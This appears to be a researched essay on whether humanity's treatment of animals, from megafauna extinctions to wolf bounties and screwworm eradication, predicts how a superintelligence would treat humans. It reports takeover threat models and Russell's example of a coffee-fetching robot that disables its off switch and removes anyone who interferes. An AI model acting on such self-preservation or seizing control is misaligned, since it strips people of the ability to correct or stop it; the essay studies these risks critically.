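# What humanity's treatment of animals suggests about how a superintelligence would treat humans

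## The comparison and the argument built on it

Humans are the only known species to have become far more capable than every other species around them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore use humanity's treatment of animals to picture how a much more capable machine might treat humans. The comparison is at least half a century old. Some use it to mean that machines might wipe humans out through indifference, others only that humans would stop being in charge. How far the history of animals supports either claim depends on why humans treated particular species as they did, and on whether the same reasons would apply to a machine.

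A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking that gives power over the world. Power is part of the definition because superhuman skill alone isn't necessarily a threat. A chess program can beat every human player, but skill at chess gives no control over land, money or weapons. In The Diary Of CEO's interview *Godfather of AI* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, similarly describes superintelligence as a system much smarter than people and better than them at almost everything. He thought one might arrive within 20 years, but allowed that it might take 50.

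### Pets, gorillas, highways and chickens

An early version of the comparison appeared in *Life* magazine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported a conversation with Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky reportedly said that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that with luck, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

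The line is usually quoted alone, but in the article it ends an argument about dependence. Industry, government and the armed forces would hand more and more decisions to computers, until switching the computers off would do too much harm. Minsky likened switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply. If such a system ranked its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, it could destroy the social order or humanity itself, and Darrach stressed that none of this required malice on the computer's part. The wording comes from a journalist's account of a conversation, and it is unclear whether Minsky stood by it. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* attributes a different remark to Minsky and ties it to 1967, a prediction that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". The quotation is better evidence that the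 idea was circulating at the time than of Minsky's considered view.

In *Homo Deus*, a book about the future, the historian Yuval Noah Harari spends the first part on animals because he considers the relationship between humans and animals the best model for relations between superhumans and humans. He advises anyone who wants to know how "super-intelligent cyborgs" might treat ordinary people to start with how humans treat their less intelligent cousins. Such cyborgs are upgraded humans, though, and might keep much of human psychology, which a machine need not have. Harari extends the comparison to machines in a later passage, quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017). He suggests that people may have become interested in the fate of lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one", and then asks about computer programs with superhuman intelligence.

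Harari concedes that the analogy is imperfect but defends it as the best archetype that people can observe rather than imagine. That is a fair reason to look at the animal record, but the best available evidence can still be poor evidence. Zoologists can establish what happened to a species, but they cannot infer from it what a machine would want. Ian Hesketh makes a related complaint about Harari's whole book in *A Big History of the Future*, arguing that its evolutionary story gets its meaning from Harari's sometimes contentious interpretation of biology rather than from biology itself.

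Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made gorillas the standard example. In his 2016 Scientific American essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he wrote that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered apes would probably wish they had not. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) called this worry the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted by both Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* and a Cato Institute book review, he defines it as whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Autonomy here means a group's control over its own movement, reproduction and future, which gorillas have lost even where people work hard to protect them. Russell does not predict in this definition that machines would kill anyone.

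Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that people who want to build a highway between two cities do not ask the animals along the route for permission. He made the comparison in interviews for the documentary *iHuman* that appeared in The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023). In a widely repeated variant, an anthill is in the path of a construction project. The builders have nothing against the ants, but the ants die because the builders gave them no weight when planning the project.

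Both examples involve indifference, which means giving another being's interests no weight without wishing it harm. The damage to the ants is a side-effect harm because the builders cause it while pursuing a goal that doesn't include hurting ants. People who fear AI usually fear indifference, not hatred. Russell dismisses the Hollywood plot of a machine spontaneously turning evil as silly.

The anthill comparison blurs indifference with ignorance, since the builders may never have noticed the ants. In the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the film *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan bears before one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The director, Werner Herzog, saw no kinship, understanding or mercy in the bears' faces. Carlsmith replies that advanced AIs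 would at least understand us, probably better than any friend or therapist does. A superintelligence that built over humanity would know what it was destroying. It could understand us perfectly well and still not care about us, though some readers will find its understanding reassuring because they think understanding tends to bring sympathy.

Hinton's version is the shortest. In the 2025 interview, he said that nobody could stop a superintelligence from getting rid of humans if it wanted to, so researchers should work on preventing it from ever wanting to. He added that anyone curious about what it is like not to be the top intelligence should "ask a chicken". *Planet of the Apps*, a 2016 Financial Times review of Harari's book, had already asked whether computers would come to treat people as people treat chickens.

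The interview's host, Steven Bartlett, then brought up his French bulldog, which has no idea where its owner goes in the morning, and Hinton agreed that the intelligence gap would be like that. Yet humans treat a French bulldog in a London home very differently from a chicken in a broiler shed, though they are vastly more capable than both. The size of the gap therefore cannot explain the difference in treatment, and most of the explanation has to lie in what people want from each animal. Hinton himself pointed out that babies get their way with their more intelligent mothers, which he credited to the work evolution had put into making mothers unable to bear the crying.

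### What the stronger party values

An animal has instrumental value to people when it serves as a means to something else, and intrinsic value when they value it for its own sake. In an example from Russell, a badly designed domestic robot cooks the family cat for dinner because it fails to account for the cat's sentimental value outweighing its nutritional value. The cat has instrumental value as meat, but a family that loves the cat values it for its own sake, and would do so even if it never caught a mouse.

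The distinction matters for the weaker party because instrumental value protects it only until something cheaper or better can do the same job. In this report, "substitution" means this kind of replacement. Substitution does not end intrinsic value, although people may hold that value weakly and may drop it when it becomes expensive.

A superintelligence could place either kind of value on humans, or neither. Its designers would presumably want it to care about people, so the worry is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. Misalignment does not require ill will. Russell, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, traces it to the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly. In *Scientific American*, he gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched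 off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, and perhaps to remove anyone who might interfere. Survival helps with almost any goal, and a machine that can reason well enough will recognize this even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

### The argument in premises

Carlsmith calls the shortest form of this reasoning the "second species" argument. Its one premise is that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with the broad abilities of a human mind or more) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He grants that this is "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump for when he has two sentences to explain the risk. In a footnote, he says that with a little more time he would add that if superintelligent AIs ended up with goals in conflict with human interests, humans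 could not stop them. The argument therefore depends largely on whether AIs would end up with such goals.

A fuller version, closer to what most users of the animal comparison seem to have in mind, runs as follows.

1. Humans control the fates of other species because humans are far more capable.
2. Humans have used that control for their own ends.
3. A superintelligence would have similar control over humans.
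4. So the fate of humans would depend on the ends of the superintelligence.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a broad description, provided that "capable" covers more than individual cleverness. Hesketh reports that Harari attributes human dominance to flexible cooperation. A lone human without tools or neighbours has little control over a gorilla. A machine's capability should therefore be judged by how much it could get done in the world, alone or with copies of itself, rather than by how it would score on a test.

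People disagree most sharply about premise 3. Minsky's point about dependence supports it, as does Russell's observation that nobody has yet invented a firewall secure against ordinary humans, let alone against superintelligent machines. On the other side, Hinton reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks people will always stay in control because they build these systems and will build them to be obedient. Animal history is weak evidence against LeCun, because gorillas had no hand in designing humans, and their loss of control cannot show what happens to a weaker party that designs the stronger one. Carlsmith concedes the same about the popular image of aliens on their way to Earth, since "we get to build the aliens in question." Russell proposes using that advantage to build machines whose only purpose is to realise human values, and which start out uncertain what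 those values are and learn about them from human choices. Such a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone, since a person reaching for the switch would be evidence that it was about to do something wrong. The proposal is still only a design, and Russell judged the problem solvable but not easy.

The conclusion does not need premise 2. If a superintelligence controlled humans, their fate would depend on its goals, whatever humans had done to chickens. The premise matters because people usually go beyond line 4 and argue that the outcome would probably be bad, and they base that claim on what humans did with their own power.

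The argument has three possible conclusions, of increasing strength. The weakest is that humans would lose control over their future, which is Russell's gorilla problem. The animal record bears most directly on this conclusion, because even well-treated animals are examples of it. A pampered dog does not decide where it lives or whether it has puppies. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to dispute premise 3, for instance by arguing that humans could keep machines obedient or bargain with them.

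The stronger conclusion that humans would be harmed does not follow from loss of control alone, since a dog can live well under its owner's control. It also requires the premise that a superintelligence would either be indifferent to humans while wanting things they need, or have a use for them that is bad for them. Animal cases can show how such motives lead to harm, even with little malice. They cannot show that a machine would have these motives, because the humans in those cases got theirs from evolution and culture, while a machine would get its own from training and design. The cases are evidence about a machine's motives only to the extent that these causes are similar.

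The strongest conclusion is that harm would come at a predictable rate, so that the share of species humans have driven extinct, for example, would give the probability of human extinction. The comparison supports this poorly, because the rate would depend on whether one counted species or individual animals, and whether one counted only large mammals or also unnamed beetles. The record also contains only one stronger party, so thousands of animal species can reveal a lot about humans but little about how stronger parties behave in general. Hinton, who is fond of the chicken comparison, does not claim such a rate. He often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but he calls the number gut feeling and says nobody knows how to estimate it, since people have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves.

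### Four questions for each case

If causes are what carry over, each animal case needs an account of its causes. Four questions bring out most of what matters.

- What did humans want from the species? They may have wanted its meat, its labour, its company or the land it lived on, or they may have wanted nothing from it at all.
- What did it cost humans to spare the species, in money, land, danger or inconvenience?
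- Did a substitute exist for whatever the species provided?
- What became of its numbers, its welfare and its autonomy?

The last question has three parts because animals can do well on one and badly on another. Chickens are enormously numerous, but few people would call that a success for chickens. A pet may be healthy and well loved but have little or no autonomy. Counting only survivors therefore makes the human record look kinder than it is in some cases, while considering only autonomy misses how much better a bulldog's life is than that of a chicken raised for meat.

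Substitution can also either harm or help a species. A species that people breed for work may nearly disappear once machines do that work, but one that people hunt may survive if they find a cheaper source of the same product. The effect depends on whether human demand was keeping the species alive or killing it off.

The comparison is stronger where a superintelligence would share the cause of the human behavior, so its most vivid versions are not always the strongest. Chickens live as they do because humans like to eat them. An AI has no appetite for meat, so Hinton's example applies only if the AI has some other use for humans. Sutskever's highway example assumes much less. The builders wanted the land for something else and did not take the animals living on it into account. A machine with large projects of its own could likewise want land, energy and materials for them, whatever it was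 made of and whether or not it felt hunger.

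## Extinctions caused by habitat loss, hunting and introduced species

Sutskever's highway illustrates a broader claim that humans wipe out other species mostly as a side effect of pursuing something else. Extinctions are a good test of this claim because biologists have spent decades working out what killed particular species. People have caused extinctions in four main ways.

- They clear habitat. A forest becomes a field, or a city pumps a river low, and the animals there die or stop breeding.
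- They introduce predators, competitors or diseases, often by accident, to places where the native animals have no defence.
- They kill animals for use, whether as food, sport, fur or medicine.
- They kill animals in order to be rid of the species, as when governments paid bounties on wolves.

Clearing habitat and introducing predators usually harm animals as a side effect. Killing animals for use is harder to classify. A hunter means to kill each animal but rarely means to wipe out the species, since that would end the hunter's livelihood. The harm to hunted species is therefore much more clearly a side effect than the harm to individual animals. This matters for the comparison with AI because an AI's wish for humanity to survive would do little for the people it killed for some use.

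### The loss of the large animals

The biggest losses came before written records. Over roughly the past 50,000 years, most of the world's largest land animals disappeared, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and the rhinoceros-sized marsupials of Australia. In their review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals with an average adult weight of a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Few species of small animals or plants died out, and no other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

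Researchers have argued for over 200 years about whether hunters or a changing climate killed off the large animals. Svenning and colleagues argue against climate by comparing these extinctions with earlier periods. There were many ice ages over the past million years, some harsher than the last one, and they didn't wipe out the continents' large animals. Relatives of the elephant lived through large swings in climate for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America, and disappeared from both continents only about 10,000 years ago. Losses were also severe in places where the climate changed relatively little, such as California and southern Australia.

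More detailed evidence also suggests that hunting, rather than climate, drove the extinctions of large herbivores. Spores of fungi that grow on dung give a rough measure of how many large herbivores once lived nearby. At several North American sites, the spores decline before the sharp cooling that some researchers blame for the extinctions. At an Australian site, they decline about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady. Mastodon tusks show that the animals matured at younger ages during their last thousand years, which would be unexpected if food had been scarce.

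The arrival of humans fits the dates better. Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while losses in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar's losses came about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago. Wherever no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated extinctions fall around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were smaller in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived alongside human ancestors. Hunting also explains why large animals were more likely to die out, because they breed slowly and even modest hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce.

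Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, tested the human and climate explanations country by country. They mapped every mammal species of at least 10 kilograms that disappeared from the world or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and found that the severity of the losses was strongly linked to the history of human settlement. Svenning is an author of both this paper and the review, so the two are not independent evidence, though the review cites other global analyses with similar results.

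Studies of single regions disagree more about what caused the extinctions. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period to estimate changes in population size in North America. They reasoned that if hunters were responsible, human numbers should have risen as animal numbers fell. Three of their cases appeared to be caused by hunting, five by climate and one by both. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021) favours climate as the explanation for the same continent, which lost at least 37 genera, or groups of closely related species. Saltré, Chadoeuf and colleagues (2019), in *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns*, link the losses in southeastern Australia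 to climate and humans acting together.

These regional results deserve some weight, but a comparison with human population growth could miss much of the hunting. A small, steady number of hunters might wipe out a slow-breeding species without any population boom, and the number of radiocarbon dates depends on what survived in the ground and what archaeologists chose to dig up. Svenning and colleagues add that the climate changed so often that almost any decline would coincide with some shift in it. The hunting explanation also has gaps. Archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia or New Guinea, and nobody knows exactly how African animals would have adapted to human hunters. Humans were probably the main cause worldwide, but how much climate contributed in particular regions remains an open question.

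If human hunting caused the prehistoric extinctions of large animals, then people armed with spears, traps and fire caused the loss most skewed towards large species since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They almost certainly didn't intend to. In South America the kill sites span about 10,000 years, so no generation of hunters would have seen more than a small part of the decline. The animals' usefulness to people didn't protect them, because people killed them for food.

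### Islands and introduced species

The evidence is much better for the past five centuries, and introduced species are far more prominent among the causes of extinction. Saban and Wiens (2025), in *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, analysed 912 plant and animal species that have gone extinct since about 1500. Most lived on islands, where invasive species were a frequent cause. Habitat loss was the most important cause on the continents, and most extinctions away from islands were in fresh water.

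Island animals are easy to wipe out because they have nowhere else to go, and many evolved without mammals or snakes to hunt them. Birds that nest on the ground or cannot fly have no defense against rats. On Guam, the brown tree snake probably arrived as a stowaway in military cargo around the end of the Second World War, and within a few decades it had killed off most of the island's native forest birds. People caused this loss through an oversight, without wanting the birds' land or meat.

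Larger landmasses have suffered the same kind of damage. Svenning and colleagues note that the thylacine (a striped marsupial predator), the Tasmanian devil and a flightless bird called the native hen all disappeared from mainland Australia at about the time people introduced the dingo. All three lived on in Tasmania, which the dingo never reached. This contrast suggests that dingoes were responsible but doesn't prove it, because the mainland's human population may have been changing too.

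Hunting, as well as introduced species, caused extinctions on islands. The first people to settle New Zealand heavily hunted the moas, giant flightless birds that were excellent food. The settlers also brought rats and dogs in their canoes. With several causes acting at once, any account that assigns each extinction a single cause oversimplifies.

### What threatens species now

For living species, the main source is the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species from "least concern" to "extinct" and records what threatens them. In *Biodiversity*, Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues (2016) used it to compare the threats to more than 8,000 species. The two biggest by far were agriculture and overexploitation, which they define as harvesting wild species faster than they can reproduce or regrow. Overexploitation affected 6,241 of the 8,688 species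 in the sample, or 72%, according to the University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016).

The category includes logging as well as hunting, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. It is therefore weaker evidence against the side-effect claim than it first seems, because its ranking does not show that deliberate killing comes ahead of everything else. NRDC's examples include the Bioko drill, a monkey that people kill for food, and the Bornean wren-babbler, a small forest bird. Loggers have no interest in the wren-babbler, but they destroy its habitat when they harvest trees.

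*LIFE*, a 2025 paper on how changes in land cover affect extinction, classes logging as land use rather than exploitation, and treats it and agriculture as the two main activities behind land-use change. Citing the Red List, it reports that agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging 46%. Those percentages presumably refer only to threatened species, since most land vertebrates are not on the threatened list. Moving logging from "exploitation" to "land use" could change which cause ranks first.

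Not every species' decline can be assigned to one cause. In Mexico's Gulf of California, people net a large fish called the totoaba for its swim bladder, which sells for high prices in China. As a side effect, the nets drown the vaquita, a small porpoise of which only a handful remain. TABLE, a platform for debates about food systems, reports that Maxwell and colleagues acknowledged that separating threats into distinct drivers may not be justified and that little is known about how the threats combine.

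Jaureguiberry and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, pooled studies that had compared the drivers of biodiversity loss. Changes in land and sea use were the largest driver, followed by direct exploitation and then pollution, with climate change and invasive species behind. In the oceans, exploitation and climate change dominated. *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* (2023) likewise names land-use change as the driver that most affects life on land and in fresh water.

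Introduced species are prominent among the causes of past extinctions but rank much lower among current pressures. This is partly because many of the island birds that rats or snakes could wipe out are already gone, while habitat clearance and harvesting now affect continental species with larger ranges. The difference also arises because Jaureguiberry and colleagues measured biodiversity loss broadly, including shrinking populations and altered communities, and a species can lose most of its population without going extinct. Saban and Wiens found that groups with many past extinctions were not consistently those at most risk today.

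Freshwater snails and mussels may be the best example of harm done purely as a side effect. Nitnaware's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* reports on the first global assessment of these species, which classed 4% of them as already extinct and listed pollution, water extraction and invasive mussels among the causes. Few of the people who draw water from a river know that the snails exist.

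### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon was probably the most numerous bird in North America. A. W. Schorger, who wrote the standard history of the species in 1955, estimated that there were three to five billion when Europeans arrived. The flocks fed on acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts, moved each year to wherever the trees had produced a heavy crop, and nested in colonies that could cover many square miles. The last known bird, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

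People had long hunted passenger pigeons, but the telegraph and the railways greatly increased the scale. Professional hunters learned of nesting colonies by telegraph, travelled to them by train, and shipped barrels of dead birds back to city markets. They netted the adults and knocked the fat young from their nests, so a colony could lose its parents and its offspring in the same season. Farmers and loggers were also clearing the eastern forests that produced the nuts the birds ate. Biologists still disagree about how much hunting and forest loss each contributed. But the final collapse took only a few decades after about 1870, and plenty of forest was still standing when it ended, which makes hunting look like the more immediate cause.

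The trade in passenger pigeons became unprofitable before the last wild birds died, but the population did not recover. One likely explanation is that the pigeons needed to nest in very large colonies. A colony of millions produced more young than the local hawks and foxes could eat, and a colony of a few hundred lacked that protection. If that is right, the species could no longer recover even when thousands of birds were still alive.

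Some farmers shot passenger pigeons to protect their grain, but nobody campaigned to exterminate the species, and dealers would have earned more in the long run if it had survived. No dealer could preserve it alone, because rivals would take any birds he spared. In 1857, an Ohio Senate committee concluded that the pigeon was so prolific that it did not need protection. Sparing the species would have cost very little, since Americans could eat chicken and pork instead. These substitutes did not save the pigeon, because a wild bird that nobody had to feed was even cheaper.

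Whalers nearly did the same to the sei whale. Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* describes how more efficient offshore whaling drove the catch to a peak between the 1950s and the 1970s, leaving about 15,000 adults. International protection then helped end hunting across most of the whale's range, and there are now about 45,000. The whale had two advantages that the pigeon lacked. Governments could restrain all the hunters at once, and they acted while enough whales were left to breed.

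### How much has survived

Nitnaware reports that 50,633 of the 180,090 species assessed in the December 2026 update of the Red List were threatened with extinction, or about 28%. The total rises with almost every edition, but much of the rise comes from assessing more species, so it doesn't by itself show a rapidly worsening crisis. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) listed 48,646 threatened species out of 172,620, also 28%, and the share in 2019 was 27% of a much shorter list.

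Far fewer species are confirmed extinct than are at risk. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reported 873 extinctions since 1500 among 105,732 assessed species. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported on a later assessment of 128,918 species, of which 902 were extinct and another 80 survived only in captivity or otherwise outside their natural range. In both counts, less than 1% of assessed species were extinct.

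Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera had gone extinct over 500 years. Ninety were animal genera, and most of the 102 were mammals or birds. Four were ray-finned fishes, a group that has thousands of genera and includes most living fish. The paper responds to an earlier claim that the loss of genera was accelerating rapidly. That claim was based only on land vertebrates, which make up less than 2% of living species.

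The low numbers are only partly reassuring, because nobody has assessed most insects, and a beetle that dies out before anyone names it isn't counted. Starting at 1500 also leaves out most known mammal extinctions. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. About 5,700 mammal species are still living. Some living species are probably doomed already, since a population can survive for decades in a patch of forest too small to sustain it permanently.

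Humans also do not yet use all of the planet's land. The 2026 paper *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* reports that 77% of land outside Antarctica is under measurable human pressure and the rest is relatively undisturbed. People use much of the 77% only lightly. Many species are alive because humans have not yet wanted the places where they live, or have lacked the means to use them. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of what humans would do with more control over the Earth's surface.

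### Which causes an AI might share

Habitat clearance carries over to AI most easily because, as with Sutskever's highway, the builders need no ill will toward the animals in the way. Greater intelligence could also make the projects bigger. The river snails, which lost their habitat, are a closer precedent for humans than the pigeons, which were hunted for their bodies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a much-repeated remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. But human bodies contain very little material compared with the farmland, rivers and power stations that humans depend on, and an AI that took those would have no need of the bodies.

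Hunting a species to extinction is a weaker guide to how a superintelligence would treat humans, because it was usually a mistake from the hunters' own point of view. The pigeon dealers destroyed their own trade because they could not restrain one another, and the mammoth hunters probably could not tell that they were causing an extinction. A single superintelligence that wanted a steady supply of something from humans would have no competitors and would presumably foresee a shortage, so it would have reason to keep some humans alive, though not necessarily in conditions those humans would choose. Several competing AIs, like the dealers, could each have a reason to take what they could before the others did.

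Species introductions, such as that of the brown tree snake to Guam, happened mostly because people did not foresee the harm. A superintelligence should make fewer of these mistakes, but that would protect humans only if it also cared about the harm it foresaw. Less capable AI systems that are deployed widely and in a hurry seem more likely to repeat this kind of accident.

Humans have driven fewer than 1% of assessed species extinct since 1500, despite caring little about most of them, which is some evidence that humanity would survive a superintelligence. This is partly because a typical species is small and needs little that humans want. Humans are large, breed slowly and live on much of the best land, which makes them more like the animals that disappeared when people arrived. Their large population offers limited protection, since passenger pigeons once numbered in the billions and still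 went extinct after hunters used the telegraph to share the locations of flocks. Humans might, however, be able to understand the technology used against them, which the pigeons could not.

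## Deliberate eradication of pests, pathogens and predators

People have sometimes wanted a species gone, unlike the passenger pigeon dealers, who would have welcomed more pigeons. Eradication means deliberately removing every member of a species from an area and keeping it out. The area can be a small island, a country or the whole world, and the species goes extinct only if it has no population anywhere else. Control aims only to reduce a species' numbers, as when a farmer traps rats every winter and expects to trap again the next year.

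Eradication also differs from side-effect harm in that people work hardest to kill the last survivors, because even a few can rebuild the population. By contrast, the pigeon trade stopped when the birds became too scarce to hunt profitably, and road builders don't pursue the ants they displace. Whether people start an eradication campaign depends mostly on how much the species threatens their lives or income, whether removal looks feasible, and whether anybody defends the species.

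### Smallpox, rinderpest and Guinea worm

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it was unusually easy to eradicate. A cheap vaccine gave lasting protection, the rash made cases easy to spot, and the virus had no animal hosts to return from. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold the virus. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying it, partly because researchers may need it to develop drugs and vaccines.

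Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and buffalo, hurt people mainly by killing their livestock. It killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa in the 1890s and contributed to a severe famine in Ethiopia. Vaccination eventually stopped it, and international agencies declared it eradicated in 2011. These two campaigns show how far people will go against a severe threat that nobody wants to protect, but they are weak evidence of how people treat animals, because a virus cannot suffer.

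The Guinea worm is an animal that few people have any sympathy for. People swallow its larvae in dirty water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 10 human cases in 2025, down from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986. Health workers achieved this without a vaccine or a medicine, mostly by teaching people to filter water and by treating ponds. Former US President Jimmy Carter, whose foundation leads the campaign, died before reaching his stated goal of outliving the last Guinea worm.

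Guinea worms also infect animals, so the human case count understates how many worms are left. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026) reports 684 infected animals in 2025, up from 664 the year before. Of these, 622 were dogs, which can catch the worm by eating raw fish. WHO won't declare the disease eradicated until animals are free of it too. National programmes therefore pay people to report suspected infections, and they investigated more than a million reports in 2025.

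The trend in 2026 is mixed. Cameroon, which had nearly two-thirds of all infections in 2025, reported 66% fewer in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. But Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) describes a new rise in animal infections in one province of Chad. Fighting also keeps health workers out of some areas. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* lists insecurity in Mali, South Sudan and Sudan, along with animal infections, as near-term threats to eradication, and Mali's programme has called for a "Guinea Worm Cease-Fire". The worm survives partly because humans are fighting one another, a problem that a single superintelligence would not have.

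### Wolves and thylacines

Wolves were a much greater threat to livestock than to people. In 1281, Edward I of England ordered a knight named Peter Corbet to destroy all the wolves in five western counties. Wolves had probably disappeared from England by about 1500 and from Scotland a century or two later. Hunters managed this without modern weapons because they had centuries to do it, the forests were shrinking, and no new wolves could walk in from the continent.

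Colonists in Massachusetts offered a bounty on wolves in 1630. The federal government began paying its own hunters in 1915, and they had killed the last of Yellowstone's wolf packs by 1926. By the middle of the century, almost all the wolves left in the 48 contiguous states lived in far northern Minnesota.

Sheep farmers in Tasmania blamed the thylacine for their losses. A land company offered bounties from 1830, and between 1888 and 1909 the colonial and later state government paid more than 2,000 bounties, at a pound for each adult. Thylacines probably killed far fewer sheep than the farmers claimed, and dogs may well have killed more. Disease and habitat loss may also have contributed to the thylacine's decline. The government gave the species full legal protection in July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in Hobart's zoo 59 days later.

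The farmers only had to believe that the thylacine was a serious threat. A superintelligence would presumably judge threats more accurately, but that would help humans only if they really were harmless to it.

### Sparrows and screwworms

Eradicating a pest can also harm the people who attempt it. In 1958, the Chinese government launched the Four Pests campaign against rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Sparrows were included because they ate grain. People tore down nests, smashed eggs, and banged pots and drums to keep the birds flying until they dropped from exhaustion.

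But sparrows also eat insects, and crop pests multiplied once the birds were gone. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs, sparing the birds for their instrumental value, which officials had overlooked. By then China was in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Historians mostly blame the state's seizure of grain and its reorganisation of farming, and it is hard to say how many deaths the loss of the sparrows added.

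The New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, seems to have no such value to people. Its larvae eat the living flesh. The main way to fight it is to rear flies by the million, sterilise them with radiation and drop them from aircraft. Craw notes in *Flesh-eating screwworm found in Texas, sparking fears for U.S. cattle* that females mate only once in their lives. A wild female that mates with a sterile male therefore leaves no offspring. This method cleared the United States by 1966. Further campaigns pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and sterile flies released in Panama then acted as a barrier.

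The barrier failed in 2023. The fly spread back north and reached a calf in Texas in June 2026. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by late November, 104 of them found that month. The article cites a UN agency's explanation, which includes more movement of animals, illegal livestock trading and gaps in surveillance.

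Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies* (2026) reports that plants in Panama and Mexico together produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, too few for the area now affected. A new plant in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027. Officials had counted only seven new infestations in August and September combined, but an entomologist thought the summer heat, rather than the sterile flies, might have kept the number low. Clearing a species from part of its range commits people to keeping it out indefinitely, and in this case they failed after decades of success.

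### Clearing islands

Islands are easier to keep clear, and conservationists have removed introduced animals from hundreds of them, mostly to save native species. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 completed attempts with no later reinvasion, 1,081 (88%) succeeded. More than half of all attempts targeted rats, and poison was the usual method. The success rate was 73% for mice and 96% for stoats and their relatives.

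The 88% leaves out 167 attempts after which the animals came back, 135 of them involving rats. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to about 78%. Spatz and colleagues acknowledge that people underreport failures, so the true figure could be lower still. Even so, this is a high success rate for removing every rat from an island. On islands where people live, the rate was 82%, only slightly below the 88%, although poisoning is much harder to organise around homes, pets and children.

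In 2016 New Zealand's government adopted Predator Free 2050, a plan to remove rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country by 2050. In 2025 it closed the state-owned company that had funded much of the work, handed the role to the Department of Conservation, and added feral cats to the list of targets. Offshore islands and fenced reserves are free of these predators, and trappers have cleared most of them from a peninsula in Wellington, but they remain common across most of the two main islands. The country will probably need tools that don't exist yet to meet the deadline.

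### Should people make a species extinct on purpose?

New genetic methods could allow people to drive some species extinct. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, a policy article in *Science*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask when that would be justified. They define full extinction as eradication everywhere outside holding facilities, and they treat the screwworm as the leading candidate. It survives across most of South America, where eradicating it with sterile flies would probably cost too much.

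They describe three ways to lower the cost.

- Scientists have already bred a screwworm strain whose female larvae die unless they receive an antibiotic. Factories could rear and release only males, which need less radiation and so stay fitter.
- Workers could release these males unsterilised, so that they pass on the female-killing gene for a few generations.
- Scientists could attach that gene to a gene drive, a genetic mechanism that passes a trait to nearly all offspring instead of about half. The trait could then keep spreading for many generations. This would require more research.

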